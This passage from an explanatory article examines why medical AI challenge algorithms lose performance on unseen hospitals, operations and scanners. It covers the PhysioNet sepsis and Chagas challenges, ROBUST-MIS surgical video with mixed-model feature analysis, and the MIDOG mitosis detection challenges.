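The published sepsis scores don't allow this bootstrap, because it needs results for each patient. They do allow a rougher interval that treats the teams as a random sample. For all 88 algorithms, the 95% interval is about 0.92 to 0.97 between A and B and −0.26 to 0.19 between A and C. The two are far apart, so the ranking clearly failed to carry over as well to C as it did between A and B. (Teams that used the same software libraries aren't fully independent, so the true intervals are probably wider.)

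#### When only the good algorithms count

The evidence is weaker for the order of the good algorithms, which matters to a hospital choosing one. Scores at A ran from −0.321 to 0.433 overall, but the best 20 algorithms there all scored between 0.392 and 0.433. With differences this small, the choice of test patients can change the order. Although both hospitals supplied training data, the restricted range alone weakened the correlation between A and B from 0.949 for all algorithms to 0.59 for these 20.

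For the same 20 algorithms, the correlation between A and C is 0.26, which is fairly compared with 0.59 between A and B. The rough intervals overlap a great deal (0.2 to 0.8 for A and B, −0.2 to 0.6 for A and C). The ranking of the leaders may have transferred less well to C, but 20 teams are too few to be sure.

The correlation with C is higher among the leaders than in the whole field because the relationship isn't a straight line. Algorithms that scored below 0.2 at A had a median score of about −0.08 at C, those in the middle had −0.23, and the top 20 had −0.16. Many of the weakest algorithms scored close to zero everywhere, as an algorithm that hardly ever raises an alarm would, and at C a score near zero beat most of the field. A single correlation of −0.033 doesn't show this pattern, so it helps to plot the scores as well.

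### Four explanations for the drop

Clifford (2020), in *The Future AI in Healthcare*, criticises models that use length of stay or the pattern of missing measurements, because these reflect what staff do as well as how ill the patient is. Clifford also warns that teams sometimes include each record's source database as an input, which almost guarantees problems at a new hospital. Reyna, Josef and colleagues say that algorithms that had learnt one hospital's data-collection habits did particularly badly at hospital C, but they publish no comparison of algorithms with and without such features.

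An algorithm's performance can drop at a new hospital because staff there order tests more or less often. If doctors at hospital A order a lactate test mainly when they suspect sepsis, an algorithm can use the presence of a result as a warning sign. At a hospital that tests everyone on admission, that rule would set off alarms for every patient. Organisers could check for this effect by deleting test results at random until the hospitals had equal testing rates, then scoring the algorithms again.

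**Sepsis prevalence.** The made-up example above shows that a lower prevalence can push a score below zero by itself. The manuscript version of the challenge paper, *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019), gives a prevalence of 8.8% at A and 5.7% at B but no figure for C. A had about 10 non-septic patients for each septic one and B had 16, yet the winner scored practically the same at both. That difference evidently did little harm, unless something else made B easier. Prevalence at C would probably have to be much lower to explain the drop alone.

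Most algorithms of this kind estimate a risk and raise an alarm when it passes a fixed threshold. If the estimates are all somewhat higher at a new hospital, the order of the patients stays the same but false alarms increase. AUC depends only on that order, and here it behaved very differently from the utility score. AUC at C had a correlation of 0.938 with AUC at A and 0.947 with AUC at B. AUC and utility were correlated at A (0.791) and B (0.839), but had almost no relation at C (0.054).

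This makes the threshold the best-supported of the four explanations, but a high rank correlation shows only that the teams kept their order, and all of their AUCs could still have fallen together. A badly placed threshold may also result from different recording habits or different patients. A direct test would reset each algorithm's threshold using a few hundred patients from C and score it on the rest. If the scores recovered, it would mean that the algorithms' risk estimates were still useful and only the threshold was wrong.

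Reyna and Clifford did something loosely similar when they combined 70 of the algorithms into a vote. A majority was enough to raise an alarm at hospitals A and B, but at C all but one of the voting algorithms had to agree. The combination scored modestly better than any single algorithm at each hospital. The stricter rule's success at C fits with the algorithms having raised too many alarms there, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since cutting alarms for any reason would have helped most of them.

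The algorithms' predictions were also especially similar at hospital C, which means that many made the same mistakes there. The cause must be either something the algorithms shared, such as their training data, or something about the hospital itself, rather than individual teams' errors.

#### One hidden hospital

The record system, testing habits, patients and possibly prevalence all differed between the familiar hospitals and C. As in the dementia challenges with a single unseen cohort, the effects of these differences are confounded, and adding more patients would not separate them. No one trained an algorithm on C's patients, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from C being a harder cohort and how much from transferring the algorithms there. Reyna and Clifford concede that C may have been so different that no algorithm could be expected to work there without some of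 its data.

Testing at more hospitals reveals more of the variation. Clifford reports on a logistic regression model that predicted deaths in intensive care, trained on 200,000 stays at 25 American hospitals. Its AUC varied widely between hospitals and was particularly poor in the southeast compared with the west and midwest. All 25 hospitals used record systems from Cerner, so differences between suppliers can't explain the spread. Region alone doesn't explain it either, because hospitals in one region may share a type of patient or a way of working, and regions contributed different numbers of patients to the training data. But with 25 hospitals, an analyst can at least begin to compare those that differ in one respect and are similar in another.

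### Later PhysioNet challenges

Clifford says the organisers generally aim for at least three independent sources of data, with at least one completely hidden. Teams get feedback on a small part of the hidden data, and their scores fall by about 5% on average when the organisers run the final test. Part of that fall comes from teams tuning to the feedback, so the new hospital does not account for all of it.

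The 2025 edition hid more cohorts. In *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025) asked teams to find people with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Because tests for the infection are scarce in many affected areas, the score was the share of infected patients whom an algorithm ranked in the 5% at highest risk. Guessing would score about 0.05. None of the three hidden Brazilian cohorts had supplied training data.

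| Hidden cohort | Median score | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|
| REDS-II, validation | 0.279 | 0.445 |
| REDS-II, test | 0.275 | 0.468 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.236 | 0.376 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.100 | 0.125 |

The organisers report falls of 1.4%, 15% and 64% from the validation median, which show how much results can differ between unseen cohorts. If the organisers had used only REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, the results would have looked much better. The falls aren't performance drops in the sense used here, because REDS-II was itself an unseen cohort and the organisers held back no patients from the training sources.

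Differences in prevalence cannot explain the low scores in ELSA-Brasil, because the organisers adjusted REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3 to match its prevalence of about 2%. They added slightly altered copies of recordings from uninfected people, which created a new difference between the cohorts. In the REDS-II test set, 280 uninfected recordings became about 13,440, or 48 versions of each. If an algorithm wrongly gave high risks to 14 of the original recordings and all their copies, these would fill nearly all the places in the top 5%. Scores on the adjusted cohorts therefore depend on rather few people.

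The training data may also have hurt performance. One source contained only infected patients and another, from Germany, only people whom the organisers assumed to be uninfected. An algorithm could label many of these recordings correctly by recognising their source, which wouldn't help in a new cohort. Most of the other training labels came from patients' own reports, while those in the hidden cohorts came from blood tests. But both problems affected all three hidden cohorts, so they don't readily explain why ELSA-Brasil was the hardest.

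PhysioNet's 2026 challenge, *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*, asks teams to predict later diagnoses of cognitive impairment from overnight sleep recordings. The organisers again use a hidden site. In April, they answered a question from Ivan H (2026) in *Scoring metrics for this year's challenge* and suggested that teams also report results from validation across the training sites, which gives an early warning of poor transfer. When the official phase opened in June, PhysioNet Challenge (2026) announced a more uniform time window for diagnoses across sites and new metrics that take age into account, since older patients are more likely to have cognitive impairment. An algorithm that has mainly learnt to recognise old age should benefit less under these metrics, and age differences between sites should distort comparisons between them less.

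## Surgical video and the image features that predict failure

The sepsis challenge measured a large drop in performance but did not establish which of several explanations was right. A surgical video challenge offers a way to test such explanations. Its organisers recorded what was visible in the images, such as smoke or a blurred instrument, and modelled which of these features were associated with poor results.

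Roß, Reinke and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019*, describe the competition, known as ROBUST-MIS. Algorithms had to find the instruments in video of keyhole surgery, in which surgeons work through small cuts and watch through a camera inside the abdomen. The organisers annotated 10,040 images from 30 operations at Heidelberg University Hospital. There were ten operations of each of three types: rectal resection, proctocolectomy (removal of the colon and rectum) and sigmoid resection (removal of the last stretch of colon before the rectum). For each test case, an algorithm received ten seconds of video and had to process the final frame. There were three tasks:

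- binary segmentation, which means marking every pixel that belongs to any instrument;
- multi-instance segmentation, which means outlining each instrument separately;
- multi-instance detection, which means finding each instrument and its rough position.

Ten teams entered the first task, seven the second and six the third, all with container submissions.

### From familiar patients to an unseen operation

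The teams trained on 5,983 images from 16 rectal resections and proctocolectomies. The organisers then tested the algorithms in three stages. Until the submission deadline, they described the operation in stage 3 only as "unknown surgery".

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16, all in the training data | 4 new | 10 new |
| Type of operation | Seen | Seen | Unseen (sigmoid resection) |
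| Test images | 663 | 514 | 2,880 |
| Binary segmentation (Dice) | 0.88 (0.73–0.92) | 0.87 (0.76–0.90) | 0.85 (0.69–0.89) |
| Multi-instance segmentation (Dice) | 0.80 (0.65–0.84) | 0.78 (0.64–0.84) | 0.76 (0.60–0.80) |
| Detection (mean average precision) | 0.96 (0.75–1.00) | 0.83 (0.78–1.00) | 0.97 (0.94–1.00) |

The scores are medians across teams, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Mean average precision is higher when an algorithm finds more of the instruments and reports fewer false ones. It was a lenient test here, because a predicted region counted as a match if its overlap with the real instrument was more than 30% of the total area the two covered.

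Roß and colleagues report that scores fell from stage 1 to stage 3 by 0.03 for binary segmentation and 0.04 for multi-instance segmentation. But the proper reference test set is stage 2, which has new patients and familiar types of operation, because the stage 1 images come from the same operations as the training images. From stage 2 to stage 3, scores fell by 0.02 in both tasks. The remaining 0.01 and 0.02 come from moving to new patients. Detection scores didn't drop, and four of the six teams did better in stage 3 than in stage 2.

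Stage 2 is an unreliable point of comparison, though, because it has only four patients, and one unusual patient could easily shift the average by more than 0.02. The organisers also chose these four because their videos were the shortest, which left more data for training.

The small drop isn't surprising. All 30 operations took place at one hospital with the same model of camera and light source, so the challenge tested transfer to a new type of operation, not a new hospital. The operations also overlap, since a rectal resection includes parts of a sigmoid resection. Roß and colleagues expect larger drops with less similar surgery, such as operations on the pancreas or upper digestive tract.

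The averages also hide some complete failures. The organisers ranked the algorithms a second time by their 5th percentile, the score that an algorithm exceeds on 95% of images. In stage 3 of binary segmentation, the best team on this measure had a Dice score of 0.52. The team that won on ordinary accuracy had 0.34, and four of the ten teams had 0.00.

### Looking for causes in four steps

The organisers first looked through the 100 images with the worst results and noticed small, transparent, moving and crossing instruments, as well as smoke. This inspection is a reasonable start, but it can mislead. If 30 of those images contain smoke, that suggests a link to failure only if smoke is rarer in the other images. Features also occur together. An electrical cutting tool produces smoke while it is close to tissue, so smoke and the tool's position are confounded.

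In a follow-up study, Roß, Bruno and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond rankings*, asked five experts to judge which features had done the damage in 100 poorly processed images. The experts disagreed with one another a good deal, and their answers also differed from the results of a statistical analysis. The researchers propose a more systematic procedure:

1. **List the suspected causes.** They drew on earlier studies and their own experience of annotating the images, and arrived at 12 suspects, including blood, smoke, motion and a dirty lens. Some suspects can affect an instrument, the background or the whole image, which made 17 features in all.
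2. **Annotate them.** A trained engineer recorded whether each feature was present in 2,728 stage 3 images containing 3,302 instruments. With eight answers per image and nine per instrument, this came to 51,542 annotations.
3. **Fit a mixed model.** The model estimates how much each feature changes the algorithms' results while taking the others into account.
4. **Improve an algorithm.** Developers then work on the features that do the most harm.

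### The mixed model

The basic model is

y = α1 + Xβ + Zu + ε

- **y** is a column of N scores, for example one for each test image.
- **α** is the expected score when none of the features is present. The **1** is a column of N ones, which adds α to every row.
- **X** is a table with a row for each image and a column for each feature, containing 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. **β** holds one number per feature, the change in score when that feature is present and the others stay the same. Statisticians call these fixed effects.
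- **Z** records which group each image belongs to, such as its patient. **u** holds one number per group, which is how far that group's scores tend to lie above or below the average. These are random effects, and the model assumes that they follow a normal distribution around zero.
- **ε** is the residual, the part of each score that the other terms don't account for. The model assumes that it is normally distributed too.

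In an invented example, α is 0.85, smoke lowers the score by 0.05 and motion lowers it by 0.10. One image has both smoke and motion, and comes from a patient whose images usually score 0.03 above average. The model predicts 0.85 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.73. If the actual score is 0.70, the residual is −0.03.

The patient term matters because frames from one operation look alike, much as the hours of one stay do in the sepsis data. An ordinary regression would treat these frames as independent and give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, measured this effect with a bootstrap on 2,231 frames from the ten stage 3 operations. Confidence intervals for the Dice scores became 2.3 times as wide (the median across algorithms) when they resampled whole operations, and then frames within them,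 instead of resampling individual frames.

#### Why precision and recall replaced Dice

A Dice score can't go below 0 or above 1, which conflicts with the assumption of normal residuals. If the model predicts 0.95, the actual score can be far lower but at most 0.05 higher. The usual remedy is the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Roß and colleagues tried it, but the residuals were still not close to normal. Complete failures may have contributed, because the logit of a score of exactly 0 is minus infinity.

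They turned to the individual pixels instead, each of which is simply right or wrong. Recall is the share of an instrument's true pixels that the algorithm marked, and precision is the share of the pixels it marked that really belong to the instrument. Dice is the harmonic mean of the two, so modelling both covers the same errors and also separates missed pixels from false ones. With π as the probability that a pixel is right, the model becomes

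log(π / (1 − π)) = α1 + Xβ + Zu

This model has no ε because the chance variation now lies in whether each pixel is classified correctly. It includes random effects for patient, image, instrument and algorithm, so the feature estimates apply to the five algorithms in the analysis as a group. The researchers fitted separate models to the 1,184 images with one instrument and the 1,031 images with several, because one instrument can cover another only in the latter.

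### Which features went with failure

In this version of the model, each β is the logarithm of an odds ratio. If precision is 0.90, the odds that a marked pixel is right are 0.90 to 0.10, or 9 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.47 lowers them to about 4.2 to 1, which is a precision of 0.81.

The study's preprint, *How can we learn (more) from challenges?* (Roß, Bruno and colleagues, 2021), gives estimates for images with two or more instruments. The table converts them to odds ratios and shows how each would change a precision or recall of 0.90.

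| Feature | Odds ratio for precision | Odds ratio for recall | Precision of 0.90 becomes | Recall of 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument covered by another instrument | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Instrument underexposed | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Instrument in motion | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Smoke in the background | No significant effect | 0.87 | – | 0.89 |

Crossing instruments hurt performance by far the most. The researchers blame the design of Mask R-CNN, the type of neural network that most teams used for this task. It first draws a box around each object and then outlines the object inside the box. Where instruments cross, one box can contain parts of both.

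Some features mattered mainly in images with a single instrument. Material over the instrument, such as a swab, had odds ratios between 0.50 and 0.75 for both precision and recall. Other objects in the background lowered precision by a similar amount but not recall, which suggests that the algorithms labeled too much of the image as instrument, for instance by mistaking a tube for one. Underexposure also had a stronger effect in these images, with an odds ratio below 0.50 for recall.

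Blood did not significantly worsen results, and neither did reflections or smoke over the instrument itself. Instruments partly covered by tissue had better results than others. Tissue is unlikely to make an instrument easier to outline, and the researchers attribute the better results to visible tissue cover occurring mostly when the rest of the instrument stands out clearly from the background. A mixed model adjusts only for annotated features, so its coefficients show associations and do not prove cause.

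The smaller effects also need some caution. The four models (precision and recall, with one instrument or several) include 66 effects, each tested at the 5% level, so about three would look significant by chance even if no feature mattered. The p-values for crossing and underexposed instruments are well below 5%, but the p-value for the effect of background smoke on recall isn't.

Reinke and colleagues also used the same annotations for a simpler comparison, between scores in images with a given feature and scores overall. In the 260 frames with intersecting instruments, the median Dice score was 0.34 lower, and for one algorithm it was 0.52 lower. This looks much worse than the odds ratios suggest, partly because the overall score includes many images with only one instrument, which are easier. The most accurate algorithm in the challenge averaged 0.82 on images with one instrument, 0.71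 with two and 0.45 with more than three. The simple comparison includes this difference in the effect of crossing, whereas the mixed model compares only images with at least two instruments. The simple comparison is therefore more useful to a surgeon who wants to know how badly an algorithm does when instruments cross, while a developer who wants to know how much of that is due to the crossing itself needs the model.

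### An algorithm built around the failures

For the fourth step, Roß and colleagues reasoned that the preceding video would help with many of the harmful features, because an instrument that is dark or hidden in one frame may have been visible a second earlier. They gave a Mask R-CNN two extra inputs, a summary of motion in the video and a second network's map of how likely each pixel was to belong to an instrument. A final clean-up step handled overlapping instruments. They then compared versions with and without these parts using the multi-instance Dice score.

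| Version | Mean | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Image and motion | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Image and instrument map | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Image, motion and instrument map | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| All three, with clean-up | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

The finished algorithm had the highest median score in stage 3 and beat the four best challenge entries on most of the seven harmful features. But the improvement from 0.50 to 0.81 makes the failure analysis look more useful than it was, because the image-only version was a weak starting point. The best teams had already averaged 0.84 in stages 1 and 2 and 0.80 in stage 3. Motion, the input most directly inspired by the analysis, added only 0.01 to the mean once the network had the instrument map. The clean-up step added another 0.01, although it helped more with difficult images, raising the 25th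 percentile from 0.63 to 0.75.

The researchers had also seen how other algorithms did on the test data, which they acknowledge as a possible advantage. Images with crossing instruments remained difficult, and parts of the method took more than two seconds per image, too slow for use during surgery. The analysis plausibly helped, but nobody built a comparable algorithm without it, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

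### Why this doesn't yet explain the drop

The model used only stage 3 images, so it can show why algorithms did worse on some sigmoid resection images than on others, but not why they did worse on sigmoid resections than on familiar operations. Crossing instruments had the largest effect within stage 3. But if instruments crossed as often in stage 2 and reduced performance as much there, they would explain none of the drop between the stages.

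To explain the drop, organisers need the same annotations for the reference test set. They can then fit one model to both cohorts and include a factor-by-cohort interaction, a term that allows a feature to do more harm in one cohort than in the other. Suppose they record smoke in both and find these average Dice scores (all invented):

| Cohort | Images without smoke | Images with smoke | Share with smoke | Overall |
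|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference test set | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.88 |
| Unseen cohort | 0.88 | 0.68 | 40% | 0.80 |

The drop is 0.08. For simplicity, the model here uses the Dice score directly:

score = α + β₁(smoke) + β₂(unseen) + β₃(smoke × unseen) + random effects + ε

"Smoke" is 1 if the image contains smoke, and "unseen" is 1 if it comes from the unseen cohort. Their product is 1 only when both are true. The four averages give α = 0.90, β₁ = −0.10, β₂ = −0.02 and β₃ = −0.10. As a check, a smoky image from the unseen cohort should score 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.68, as in the table. The drop then has three parts:

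- Smoke is more common in the unseen cohort, which costs (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.10 = 0.02.
- Scores are lower in the unseen cohort even without smoke, which costs 0.02.
- Smoke does more harm in the unseen cohort, which costs 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04.

Smoke explains 0.06 of the 0.08 drop. It lowers the score by 0.20 in 40% of the unseen cohort's images, which reduces that cohort's mean score by 0.08, but it also reduces the mean score on the reference test set by 0.02. The remaining 0.02 of the drop has other causes. An analyst who had annotated only the unseen cohort would not have known about the smoke effect in the reference set and might have attributed the whole drop to smoke.

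The three parts also need different responses. Extra smoke makes the new cohort harder, and reweighting for case mix can adjust for it. A larger effect of smoke may mean that the algorithms never learnt to handle the kind of smoke this operation produces, in which case more varied training images could help. The 0.02 that affects all images suggests a cause that nobody has annotated.

#### Difficulties with the interaction

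The split depends a little on which cohort's smoke penalty is used. The first part above uses the reference cohort's penalty of 0.10. With the unseen cohort's penalty of 0.20, the extra smoke would account for 0.04 of the drop and the larger penalty for only 0.02. Organisers should choose one convention before they see the results.

An interaction can also come from crude labels. If smoke is thicker in the unseen operation, a yes-or-no label will make the algorithms appear to perform worse in the same smoke. Grading the smoke as light or heavy would help distinguish thicker smoke from greater sensitivity to it. Training the same kind of algorithm on the new operation would show whether the lost performance can be recovered, as in the split between difficulty and transfer.

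The choice of scale matters when the model uses odds, as it did in ROBUST-MIS. An odds ratio of 0.47 lowers a precision of 0.90 to 0.81, a loss of 0.09, but lowers 0.60 to 0.41, a loss of 0.19. A feature can therefore lower the score more in the weaker cohort even if its odds ratio is the same in both and the model contains no interaction. It is safest to convert the model's predictions back to ordinary scores before dividing up the drop.

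Finally, the number of patients limits what the model can establish. Smoke comes and goes during an operation, so each patient provides both smoky and clear images to compare. The model should still let the effect of smoke vary from patient to patient, or one unusual operation could be mistaken for a difference between cohorts. The general effect of the unseen cohort is harder to estimate. In ROBUST-MIS, the estimate would rest on four patients in stage 2 and ten in stage 3, and on a single unseen type of operation. This also limits how many cohort-level factors anyone could test.

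The ROBUST-MIS organisers may already have most of what they need for such an analysis. Roß and colleagues report 195,148 annotations across the training and test data, which at about 19 per image would cover roughly the whole dataset, and the organisers ran every algorithm on stage 2. Roß and colleagues also found that the features were about as common in the test data as in the training data. If the same is true of stages 2 and 3, a change in how often these features occur can explain little of the 0.02 drop, and the interactions would be more interesting.

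### Later work

Few researchers seem to have taken up the whole procedure. Roß and colleagues searched 5,390 papers published between 2004 and 2021 at MICCAI, the main conference on medical image analysis. Only 1.7% used mixed models, and none used them to find the strengths and weaknesses of algorithms. Surgical research has been slow to change since. Reinke and colleagues examined 46 surgical AI papers from MICCAI 2023 and found that only 5% of the studies with grouped data, such as many frames per patient, accounted for the grouping. A simpler check of 89 papers from 2025 showed no general improvement in validation.

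Grouping the frames differently can also change which algorithm wins. ROBUST-MIS had pooled all frames for its ranking by worst-case performance. When Reinke and colleagues recalculated the binary segmentation ranking in five other ways, for example by operation or by phase of surgery, the winner changed in four of them. Phase could also contribute to a performance drop, since phases that are hard for algorithms may take up more time in a new type of operation. Organisers could annotate the phase and test it in the same way as smoke.

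Studies of people routinely test for interactions between a factor and a cohort. *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026), for example, describes an experiment in which experts and novices guided a needle using different visual cues. Its mixed models included a random effect for each participant and an interaction between cohort and cue, to test whether the cues affected the two groups differently. A challenge could use the same structure, with seen and unseen patients in place of experts and novices and image features in place of cues.

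Organisers can also control the features instead of only recording them. *SegSTRONG-C* (2024), a challenge on outlining surgical tools, used a robot to repeat the same movements with and without smoke, with and without blood, and with changes in brightness or background. Because the tools move the same way each time, a lower score in the smoky version is much stronger evidence that smoke caused the failure than a coefficient from ordinary surgical video would be. To explain a drop between cohorts, however, organisers would still need to know how common smoke is in each cohort and whether real smoke affects the algorithms as much as staged smoke does.

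## Mitosis detection on new scanners, tumours and tissue regions

Pathologists can put one glass slide through several scanners or take several regions from it, much as a robot can repeat the same surgical movement with and without smoke. Three challenges called MIDOG (Mitosis Domain Generalization) used this to different degrees. Algorithms had to find mitoses, or dividing cells, in images of tumour tissue. Pathologists count mitoses because tumours with many of them tend to be more aggressive, but they often disagree about individual cells, since dying or darkly stained cells can look much like dividing ones.

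The organisers ran containers on hidden images and ranked them by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of mitoses found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of mitoses missed. The organisers added up these counts over all images before calculating the score.

### 2021: new scanners at one hospital

Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, ran a pilot experiment on the first challenge's training data, which had 50 breast cancer cases per scanner, all from one Dutch hospital. Aubreville held out ten images from each of three scanners for testing and trained the same kind of network on the other 40, one scanner at a time. The table gives the average F1 over five training runs.

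| Trained on | Tested on Hamamatsu XR | Tested on Aperio CS2 | Tested on Hamamatsu S360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.390 | 0.751 | 0.433 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.432 | 0.574 | 0.721 |

The average score was 0.683 on the same scanner and 0.359 on a different one. Because every scanner had the same amount of training data, the table can also be used to separate difficulty from transfer loss, which Koh and colleagues could not do for their datasets. A network trained on XR images scored 0.578 on the XR and 0.190 on the S360, a raw drop of 0.388. But the S360 images were easier for a network trained on them (0.721), so the transfer loss is 0.721 − 0.190 = 0.531, and the raw drop understates it by 0.143. In the other direction, the raw drop is 0.289, of which 0.143 is difficulty and 0.146 is transfer loss. These figures are rough because there were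 only ten test images per scanner, but the raw drop is clearly a poor guide to the transfer loss.

*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge. The organisers took 300 breast cancer cases from the hospital, split them at random into training and test sets, and then randomly assigned the cases in each set to scanners. One laboratory had stained all the tissue. Differences between scanners should therefore not come from case mix or staining, except by chance.

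Teams received labelled images from three scanners and unlabelled images from a fourth, D. The final test had 20 cases from each of four scanners. The 20 cases from new patients on scanner A make a proper reference test set.

| Scanner | In the training data? | Winner's F1 | Median F1 of 12 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Hamamatsu XR) | Yes | 0.793 | 0.79 |
| D (Leica GT 450) | Images without labels | 0.728 | 0.65 |
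| E (3DHISTECH Panoramic 1000) | No | 0.781 | 0.75 |
| F (Hamamatsu 2.0RS) | No | 0.634 | 0.63 |

The median team lost about 0.03 on scanner E and 0.16 on scanner F, even though F was a Hamamatsu machine, like two of the training scanners, and E came from a manufacturer absent from the training data. An organiser who recorded only "scanner vendor" as a dataset factor could not have explained why the drop was larger on F.

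The losses were much smaller than in the pilot. One of the organisers' baselines used the same family of network with ordinary image augmentation (random changes to brightness, contrast and so on), and its score fell from 0.687 on A to 0.657 on E and 0.606 on F. It was trained on labelled images from three scanners instead of one, though also on more images.

Aubreville and colleagues suggest that scanner F's image quality may also make mitoses harder for both people and algorithms to identify, but nobody trained on F to test this. With only twenty cases, the winner's 95% interval on F is wide, from 0.583 to 0.732. The organisers had scanned every slide on scanner A as well as on its assigned machine, so they could have removed differences between patients from the comparison by scoring each algorithm on both scans of the same slide.

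### 2022: new tumours, laboratories and species

The second challenge changed much more at once. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2023) defines a domain as one combination of tumour type, species, laboratory and scanner. Teams trained on 405 cases from six domains, one of them without labels, and the organisers tested nine teams' algorithms on 100 cases from ten other domains, including tumours from dogs and cats. The best F1 was 0.764, slightly above the 0.748 that won in 2021. This comparison doesn't show whether the new tumours lowered performance, because the patients and teams were different and the organisers held back no test patients from the training domains to provide a reference score.

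They did look for causes with a mixed model of the F1 score on each image, with team as a random effect. Three conditions were new in the test set, and each went with a lower score:

- a new scanner, the Hamamatsu S60 (0.047 lower than the most common scanner);
- cats (0.063 lower than dogs);
- spindle cells, which are long and thin (0.052 lower than clustered cells).

All three were statistically significant, but they may not be three separate causes.

 

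Aubreville and colleagues concede that the new scanner's cases also came from a new laboratory. All 20 were tumours of the brain or its lining. The spindle-cell group contained one of these tumour types, plus a cat sarcoma and canine haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of blood vessels. Only the haemangiosarcoma combined spindle cells with a familiar species and scanner, and it was among the tumours on which the algorithms did best. The cat effect is just as doubtful. Scores were 0.135 lower on the cat sarcoma than on haemangiosarcoma, but the 0.020 drop on cat lymphoma was well within chance.

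The organisers fitted a separate model for each factor, so none of these estimates adjusts for the other factors. The models also lack the random effect for patient that the analysis of surgical video included. Their standard errors are about what 140 independent scores per tumour type would give, but those scores came from 14 algorithms (counting baselines and second entries) run on the same ten patients. If the algorithms tended to fail on the same images, the true uncertainty could be up to nearly four times as large, and the cat effect might not be significant.

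One comparison in this challenge isolates the effect of the labels. After the competition, an expert relabelled 98 of the test cases using a second stain that marks dividing cells. The new labels included 15% more mitoses, and every algorithm's recall fell, although the ranking hardly changed. The images and the algorithms' detections had not changed, so the drop in recall came entirely from the relabelling.

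### 2025: three regions from every slide

In the first two challenges, a pathologist chose each image from a hotspot, the part of the tumour where mitoses seemed densest. This follows clinical practice, but software that searches a whole slide will also encounter inflamed, dying and badly scanned tissue. According to the competition's page, Grand Challenge's *Mitosis Domain Generalization Challenge 2025 (MIDOG)* (2025), the third edition was meant to simulate real use, where no region is guaranteed to be free of such tissue.

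Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*, report the results. The test set had 122 cases, one per patient, from 12 types of human, dog and cat tumour. The organisers took three regions of 2 mm² from each slide:

- **Hotspot:** a pathologist chose an area of good quality with the highest apparent density of mitoses.
- **Random:** a program chose any area in which tissue covered at least 80% of the image.
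- **Challenging:** a pathologist looked for cells that resemble mitoses, such as dying cells and dark nuclei, and for ink, folds and blurred patches.

One slide was too small for a suitable random region, which left 365 regions. Eighteen teams submitted detection algorithms, and the final table ranks 14. The winner had an F1 of 0.740 over all regions. The next table shows averages across teams.

| | Hotspot | Random | Challenging |
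|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.479 |
| Precision | 0.805 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Recall | 0.682 | 0.685 | 0.662 |

How organisers choose regions is therefore a separate dataset factor, and here it changed F1 by 0.256. All three regions come from the same slide, so differences in patient, tumour, laboratory, stain or scanner cannot explain the gap.

The organisers reused their 2022 labels for most hotspots and labelled the other regions by a slightly different procedure, which they expect had little effect. The "challenging" regions also combine several problems. To learn whether ink, blur or dying cells lowered performance, someone would have to annotate them, as the surgical organisers did with smoke and motion.

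#### More mistakes or fewer mitoses?

Aubreville and colleagues report that the false positive rate was 208% higher in challenging regions than in hotspots. This rate is the share of detections that were false (one minus precision), which was 19.5% in hotspots and 60.0% in challenging regions, or 3.08 times as high. The number of false detections did not necessarily triple, because the share also rises when there are fewer real mitoses to find, as it did with rare cancers in the RARE25 example.

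The published averages allow a rough check. For every real mitosis, an algorithm makes

recall × (1 − precision) / precision

false detections. That is 0.17 in hotspots and 0.99 in challenging regions, or six times as many. If challenging regions contained a sixth as many mitoses as hotspots, the number of false detections would be the same in both, and the lack of targets would account for the whole fall in precision.

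The organisers plot the mitoses in each region without giving totals by region type. They do report that hotspots had the most and challenging regions the fewest. The precision for all regions combined, 0.704, helps to narrow this down. If the three types had contained equal numbers of mitoses, combined precision would have been about 0.56. To reach 0.704, most of the mitoses must have been in hotspots. These invented totals fit:

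| | Hotspot | Random | Challenging | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real mitoses (assumed) | 700 | 200 | 80 | 980 |
| Mitoses found | 477 | 137 | 53 | 667 |
| False detections | 116 | 86 | 79 | 281 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

They also reproduce the combined recall of 0.681. Somewhat different proportions would also fit, but if challenging regions had the fewest mitoses, they had at most about a seventh as many as hotspots. On this estimate, the algorithms made no more false detections in challenging regions than in hotspots of the same size, and probably fewer.

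This treats averages across teams as if they described a single algorithm, so it could be somewhat off. One team's scores support the same conclusion without that assumption. *Team Westwood Solution for MIDOG 2025 Challenge* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.732 in hotspots, 0.655 in random regions, 0.528 in challenging regions and 0.697 overall. These four scores are consistent only if the algorithm made at most 36% as many errors (false detections plus missed mitoses) in challenging regions as in hotspots.

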